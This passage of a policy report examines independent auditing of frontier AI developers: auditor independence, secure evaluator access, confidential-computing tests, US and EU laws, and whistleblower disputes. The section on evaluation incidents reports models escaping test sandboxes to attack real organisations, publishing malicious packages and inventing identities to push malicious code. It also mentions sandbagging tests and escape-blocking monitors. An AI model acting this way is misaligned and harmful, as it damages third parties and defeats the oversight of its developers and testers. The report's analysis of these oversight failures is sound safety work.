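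METR's six people at Anthropic have weaker protection against the same problem. Regulators limit it by rotating examiners between banks. METR could rotate its staff too, but each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems, and METR has few people to spare.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

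This system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors who reported accurately risked losing clients to auditors who were willing to report falsely.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

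- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks more closely earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the result.

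The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest change next to the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator could act on the audits once they were believable.

The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, because all the plants in the new system got every change. Someone who copied only the central fund might get much less benefit. The Gujarat reports also mostly covered physical quantities with legal limits. Two technicians can measure soot from the same chimney and compare readings, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer.

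Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors, and the plants in Gujarat had to accept whichever one they were assigned. Few organisations could examine a frontier developer's training, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can refuse any auditor it doesn't like. This will change somewhat as laws come into force, such as the one in Illinois that requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. But a law that requires an audit and lets the company pick the auditor would reproduce the system that failed in Gujarat.

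Central payment and re-checks would be easier to adopt now. Companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes, so that no single company could cut off an evaluator's funding. A second team could repeat part of an evaluator's work. If the evaluator had misjudged five of 50 transcripts, a second team that re-judged ten of the 50 at random, and recognised every mistake it saw, would have a 69% chance of catching at least one. Re-checks would make careless or flattering judgements riskier for an evaluator's reputation, though they wouldn't settle a difficult question such as how much AI has sped up research.

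### Levels of assurance and the shortage of evaluators

Companies can describe very different exercises as an audit. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. The paper considers this the best practice at the time and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, auditors would rely even less on the company's word and examine more of its systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. AAL-3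 and AAL-4 are not feasible yet, so the paper calls for research and pilots.

METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than short pre-release tests do, because it covers internal records and the company's practices. It is still far from AAL-4, because six people can't rule out that a company of Anthropic's size has hidden something from them.

The levels mostly describe how much an auditor can verify, and a company could give deep access to an auditor it expects to be friendly. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore treats independence separately. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that terms be standardised so companies can't shop for favourable ones. It also recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors. A cooling-off period could have dealt with the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised, whereas a disclosure rule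 would only reveal them.

However, much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Few people outside the leading developers have managed a large training run and learned where its records might be misleading. A cooling-off period of several years for former staff would exclude some of the best candidates from a profession that hardly exists yet. A narrower rule could let former staff start work as evaluators immediately, but not evaluate their former employer, and could bar all evaluators from negotiating for a job with a company they are evaluating.

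Demand for evaluators is growing quickly, partly because of the six companies' December promise to the White House. The same few organisations appear in most of the existing arrangements and helped shape the proposals. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends more work of the kind they do. That doesn't make it wrong, but governments should also hear from auditors in other industries, who would have less to gain.

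Accenture could help with resources. If it and Anthropic spread their planned $2 billion evenly over five years, they would spend $400 million a year, 40 times the budget of the US government's AI testing centre. But a large firm with clients to serve has the commercial ties that METR avoids. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that Congress set up in 2002 to inspect the accountants of public companies. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An accredited firm would then risk losing all its audit work if it were lenient with one client, so even Accenture would have a financial reason to report unfavourable findings about Claude.

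## Protecting models and secrets while outsiders test them

Wider access carries risks even when the evaluator is independent of the company. Someone may steal the weights, trade secrets may leak, someone may misuse a version with reduced safeguards, or the model itself may do damage during a test, including to third parties. Companies mostly cite theft and leaks when they restrict access, but the model itself did the damage in the most serious incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026.

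### Which access creates which danger

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with input from 39 experts. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without the access, and "medium" means the access helps but is not the main route.

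| Danger | Access that creates it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Reading the model's internals | High |
| A copy trained on the model's answers | Sending queries | Medium |
| Leaked training methods | Seeing the training data | High |
| Misuse of a model without its safeguards | Changing the model's internals, including by fine-tuning | High |
| Damage by the model during a test | Tools and internet access | Not rated |

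The matrix has no row for a reduced-safeguard version supplied by the company. The closest row covers the ability to change the model's internals, which can also remove safeguards. The paper also focuses on harm that people cause, so it has no rating for a model that misbehaves during a test.

Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A few of the threats do have precedents. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In April 2026 a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Tom's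 Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the access to a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. The contractor wasn't described as an evaluator, but an intruder could misuse an evaluator's account in the same way.

Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate the answers. Permission to change the model got the worst ratings overall, but fine-tuning, which changes the model, was the most useful method in UK AISI's sandbagging game. One concern is that an intruder could plant a flaw that reaches every user. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy can't do that, and the company can delete the copy afterwards, though someone could misuse it before then.

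### When outside tests reached real systems

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its past hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in test environments run by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

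In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened, the earliest of them in April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so reading 1,000 runs at random would have given a 4% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue,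 and it regretted relying on what the models said they believed. Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff.

The same scenario led to incidents with other developers' models. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August and Google confirmed three in September, according to news reports collected by Willison (2026). Google had known since July but had not considered its cases serious enough to disclose. When a few evaluators serve the whole industry, one evaluator's mistake can affect most of the leading developers.

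Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It was hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests, which leaves little time to check thousands of runs, though the company doesn't blame the deadline.

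UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access when it ran seven models on a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

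UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI had not told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online. In some runs an error in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against treating that summer's disclosures as one repeated failure. Checking the network before each test would have prevented the incidents at Irregular but would not have helped at UK AISI, which already knew the agents were online.

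Anthropic made the most detailed changes. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

- Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task without leaving the test environment.
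- Tell the model which targets and actions are off limits.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts during its own tests and alerts a person. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

OpenAI's response on 4 August was less specific. The company promised to review its approval process for internet access and lowered safeguards, and how testers monitor runs and report incidents. UK AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and expanded its manual review of what models do.

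These precautions can make tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic therefore allows exceptions for unreleased models if the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

### Secure rooms, managed laptops and codenames

Many protections are much older than AI. Evaluators can work on a company's premises, which makes it easier to keep sensitive files off outside computers. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces for studying sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's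 competitive decisions. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions, making their credentials expire automatically, and requiring evaluators to destroy data.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The lowest is public, and the highest is restricted to a few people inside METR. An unreleased model gets a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. METR also controls which programs can run on its computers and allows only approved devices to access most services. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn, for example, that even saying METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something.

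These rules limited the damage from one of METR's two notable security incidents of 2026. In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server whose login check had silently failed. METR (2026) reports that a thief took a key from the server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice the theft because its tests normally use huge numbers of tokens. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so METR received no bill that would have shown the extra use.

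In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs. An independent researcher reported the flaw and received a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

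Need-to-know rules worked in March because the researcher had little worth stealing. They would not have helped in May if the attackers had found the flaw, because the sensitive outputs were already in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead and added spending alerts.

### Testing a model that stays encrypted

Confidential computing lets an evaluator run code on a model without being able to copy it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a "glass-box" system that would use this technology for white-box tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the underlying procedure. Combining the two gives these steps:

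1. The company or the evaluator starts a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. The key stays in the hardware, where even the cloud provider can't read it.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to, and send nothing if it doesn't.
3. The company sends the model and the evaluator sends its questions and code, all encrypted. Only the protected hardware can decrypt them.
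4. Each side approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its own code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. The evaluator's code examines the model through a standard interface that supplies measurements of its internal activity but never the weights.
6. A final check limits what can leave. The agreed results go out, and the enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

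The interface for internal activity and the limit on outgoing data come from the glass-box proposal. The limit protects weights better than it protects secrets. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, and the limit is ten megabytes a day. Smuggling out all the weights would take more than 500 years, but a useful description of the model's design might fit into a few kilobytes and leave on the first day.

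The signed fingerprint proves which software ran on a genuine chip. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, says auditors can also be sure they are testing the correct weights. This requires a fingerprint of the weights and evidence that the company deploys those same weights. The method can't prove that the evaluator ran good tests or interpreted the results correctly.

Both sides have to assume that the chip's built-in secrets haven't leaked, that the software has no serious flaw, and that the cloud provider and chip maker aren't colluding. This assumption was weaker than usual in Trask and colleagues' pilot, because Google provided the cloud, helped verify the fingerprint and owned the model under test. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code. One of them, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knowingly accepted this.

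| Project | Model | Did it examine internals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, an old public model | No |
| Google, AVERI, Singapore's AI safety institute and others, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model | No |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | Not known | It tried out an interpretability tool |
| Glass-box proposal, 2026 | None | Only on paper |

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the GPT-2 trial as a rehearsal for one in which both the model and the questions would be secret. Google DeepMind (2026) announced such a test on 27 August. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a lightweight model that ran on a single graphics processor, although Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class". The glass-box system has not run on any frontier model. According to its proposal, the confidential hardware is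 ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the interface to the model's internals.

The Google pilot also protected the evaluators' secrets. *Position* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. A developer that sees test questions may train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Their pilot used questions from the AILuminate benchmark that had never been shown to any model, and Google did not see them.

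Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reported that running tests on its prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for newer protected graphics processors. They say the main delays now come from legal agreements and code review.

### Whether security justifies refusing deep access

Companies have good reason not to let evaluators take model weights away. A company can't take back a leaked model, as Meta discovered with LLaMA, and the attacks on METR suggest that thieves already see evaluators as a way into AI companies. But white-box testing doesn't require the weights to leave the company, because evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as Goodfire's planned analysis of OpenAI's models suggests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*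 recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

The incidents at Irregular and UK AISI do little to justify refusing deep access. The damage came from hacking tests run with an open network and too little monitoring. Such tests don't require access to a model's internals, so a company that allowed only black-box tests would have faced the same risk.

Trade secrets are harder to protect by engineering, because an evaluator who investigates how a company trains its models has to learn something about its methods. *Auditor in a box* proposes a partial solution in which an open-source language model inside protected hardware runs agreed commands on private data. This might answer a narrow question, such as whether monitoring covered every training run, without showing the auditor the logs. In an open-ended investigation, the auditor would still need to see the records,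 so the company would have to rely on contracts and need-to-know rules.

Existing engineering can therefore address much of the concern about stolen weights, at least when evaluators work on the company's machines. Remote white-box testing is promising but unproven for the largest models, which would need many protected machines working together. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access may be suitable if privacy-preserving tools can support it. The glass-box proposal recommends a small pilot facility to test this. The most informative pilot would use a current frontier model, invite a red team to try to extract its secrets, and publish how much the team extracted.

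## Laws on outside testing and on staff who disclose

Outside evaluators have mostly needed a company's consent to test its models. The EU and three American states now regulate frontier developers, but their requirements for outside testing vary widely. California and New York mainly require developers to describe any outside testing. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to arrange outside testing, with exceptions, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

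### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Act does not specify whether staff or outsiders must do the testing.

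The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is more specific. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

A signatory must test its model in-house and also have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, so a developer's most capable new model should rarely qualify. The second is for a company that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one.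 The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is easier to abuse because the company judges who is qualified.

Evaluators should get whatever access suits the risk and the method, which may include the raw chain of thought, internal activity, gradients, the version with the fewest safeguards, and information about the training data and earlier tests. Charnock and colleagues' three access levels are based on these standards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was shorter, but this doesn't prove a breach, since Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet the code.

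After a model's release, the code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model on the market, its chain of thought and a version with minimal safeguards. Signatories promise not to take legal action against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and they limit delays more tightly than most contracts evaluators have signed.

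Companies can still keep a lot from the public. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives a detailed report on each one. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office can also demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This is the power in these laws closest to a bank examiner's, because the public authority picks the evaluator and the company can't lawfully refuse. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

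The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 sought later dates for high-risk AI systems, but not for these duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover very capable models trained with less computing, so California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

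AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which gives the law's full text, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess" both catastrophic risks and the developer's protections against them. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by writing that it used none. SB 53 gives evaluators no right of access. It does help them slightly, because supplying a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can share an unreleased model with testers without having to publish its release report early.

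A developer does not have to publish that public report for a model that only its staff use. Instead, it sends summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

A developer may redact from its public documents whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than the redaction terms of METR's November study, but they cover only documents that the law requires.

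Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face had no such reported effects. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so it is debatable whether the break-in falls under this category.

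Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

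An early dispute supports this objection. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. An outside group had to raise the issue, and it could argue only from public documents because it didn't have OpenAI's internal records.

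California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

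New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The revised Act largely follows California's and uses the same computing threshold, but it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act alongside the state's Attorney General. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the office can also make rules. New York could therefore make its requirements more detailed without passing another law.

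Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers will have to "retain an independent third party" to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. But the developer hires the auditor, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat.

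| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside testing | Enforcement | From | What a company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk; the code binds signatories | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | AI Office, with fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Commercial secrets, from the public |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Attorney General | January 2026 | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons |
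| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | New state office and Attorney General | January 2027 | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Yearly independent audit | Much as in California and New York | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Not known for audit results |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | External auditor | None | September 2026; auditor by 31 December | No published limit |

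### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord creates no legal duties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board. According to Anthropic, the companies agreed to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

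The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the White House published some, which Stan lists. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

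The accord does not penalise a company that misses these dates. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That describes the legal position fairly, though the public deadlines make a failure easy to notice.

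State law could make some of these promises enforceable. SB 53 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. A company can choose whether to include the accord's external audit in that framework, but if it does, California could fine it for skipping the audit.

### The case against mandatory audits

California legislators twice considered compulsory audits before Illinois adopted them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor later vetoed, would have required audits starting in 2028. An earlier draft of SB 53 also included a yearly audit requirement, which is not in the final law. It would have started in 2030 because the Assembly committee considered AI auditing a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow.

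Auditors are scarce, but the revenue and computing thresholds limit demand to a small group of rich developers. A legal deadline also gives new firms a reason to train staff, which they may not do while the work depends on invitations. If there are too few good auditors by 2028, companies may hire poor ones to comply, and Illinois would do better to postpone the audits than to accept bad ones.

An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, gave the results to the right people and put the required safeguards in place, even if nobody knows how to prove that the model is harmless. Critics can argue that auditors have no settled standards to apply, and UK AISI's doubts about certifying models as safe support them, but checking compliance is easier than certifying safety.

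Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. At a deliberately high rate of $1,000 an hour, an audit as long as METR's November study would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The company's own engineers would also have to spend time on it, and an audit of every safeguard would take longer, but the cost would still be small compared with the revenue of the leading developers.

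False assurance is a more serious problem, because each developer writes the framework it has to follow. A company with vague commitments could pass an audit more easily than one with demanding commitments, and the public might take both results as proof of safety. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, if OpenAI's framework had two plausible readings, an auditor who accepted the company's would have found full compliance.

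But an auditor could have pointed out the ambiguity before the release, whereas the Midas Project could only complain afterwards. To be useful, an audit report would have to state how the auditor read each unclear commitment and what access the auditor had. If it said only that the company passed, readers could misunderstand the result in the way critics fear. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Independent verification is an improvement on taking a company's word, even if the company still writes the commitments.

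### Staff as a source for outsiders

Employees can tell outsiders where to look, which no required document does. But staff at most companies sign confidentiality agreements, some of which have covered much more than trade secrets. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

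In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.

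By then, OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had shared a planning document with outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak. But Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him instead of warning him was a memo about the company's security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

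SB 53 adopted part of what the letter asked for. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The law also bans contracts that forbid these reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly.

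Under the law, if an employee shows in court that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. When deciding whether to temporarily block the company's action, a judge must consider whether that action would deter other staff from speaking up.

These protections cover an employee's reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The new section also excludes most staff, a restriction that *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects those employees when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government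 or a superior.

EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public. Illinois has strengthened internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees soon showed how much it can matter which recipients the law protects disclosures to. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and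 Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers it parted ways with "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish details. It later told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

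The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason, only verbally, and never specified what Korbak had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reported being accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was Wang's access to an executive's email. Wang had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not done so.

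On 8 October the fired employees published a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also denied sharing concerns with The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors, and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that, in an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

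The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reason not to publish the details of a personnel case, but without them outsiders can't tell whether it involved a serious leak or an ordinary conversation with an evaluator. The researchers' worst fear did not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. But the terms it gave Apollo that month let evaluators speak freely only with approved staff.

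SB 53 would probably not protect any of them for what they told METR. Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that they were covered employees, because they were investigating a serious incident. Wang's case is less clear. But METR is neither a public authority nor a superior at OpenAI, so even a well-founded warning to METR would fall outside the new section. California's general whistleblower law would not cover such a warning either.

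They would have a stronger claim if they had raised a qualifying danger with their managers and OpenAI had fired them partly for that. OpenAI would then have to meet the law's high standard of proof, which vague references to misconduct would not satisfy. NPR reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. Neither their letter nor their posts, as reported, identify an internal warning that meets the law's conditions.

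OpenAI had asked Korbak to talk to METR, so the case may be less about whistleblowing than about which information Korbak had permission to share. A company could avoid such disputes by telling the employee in writing what to share and whom to ask about anything else.

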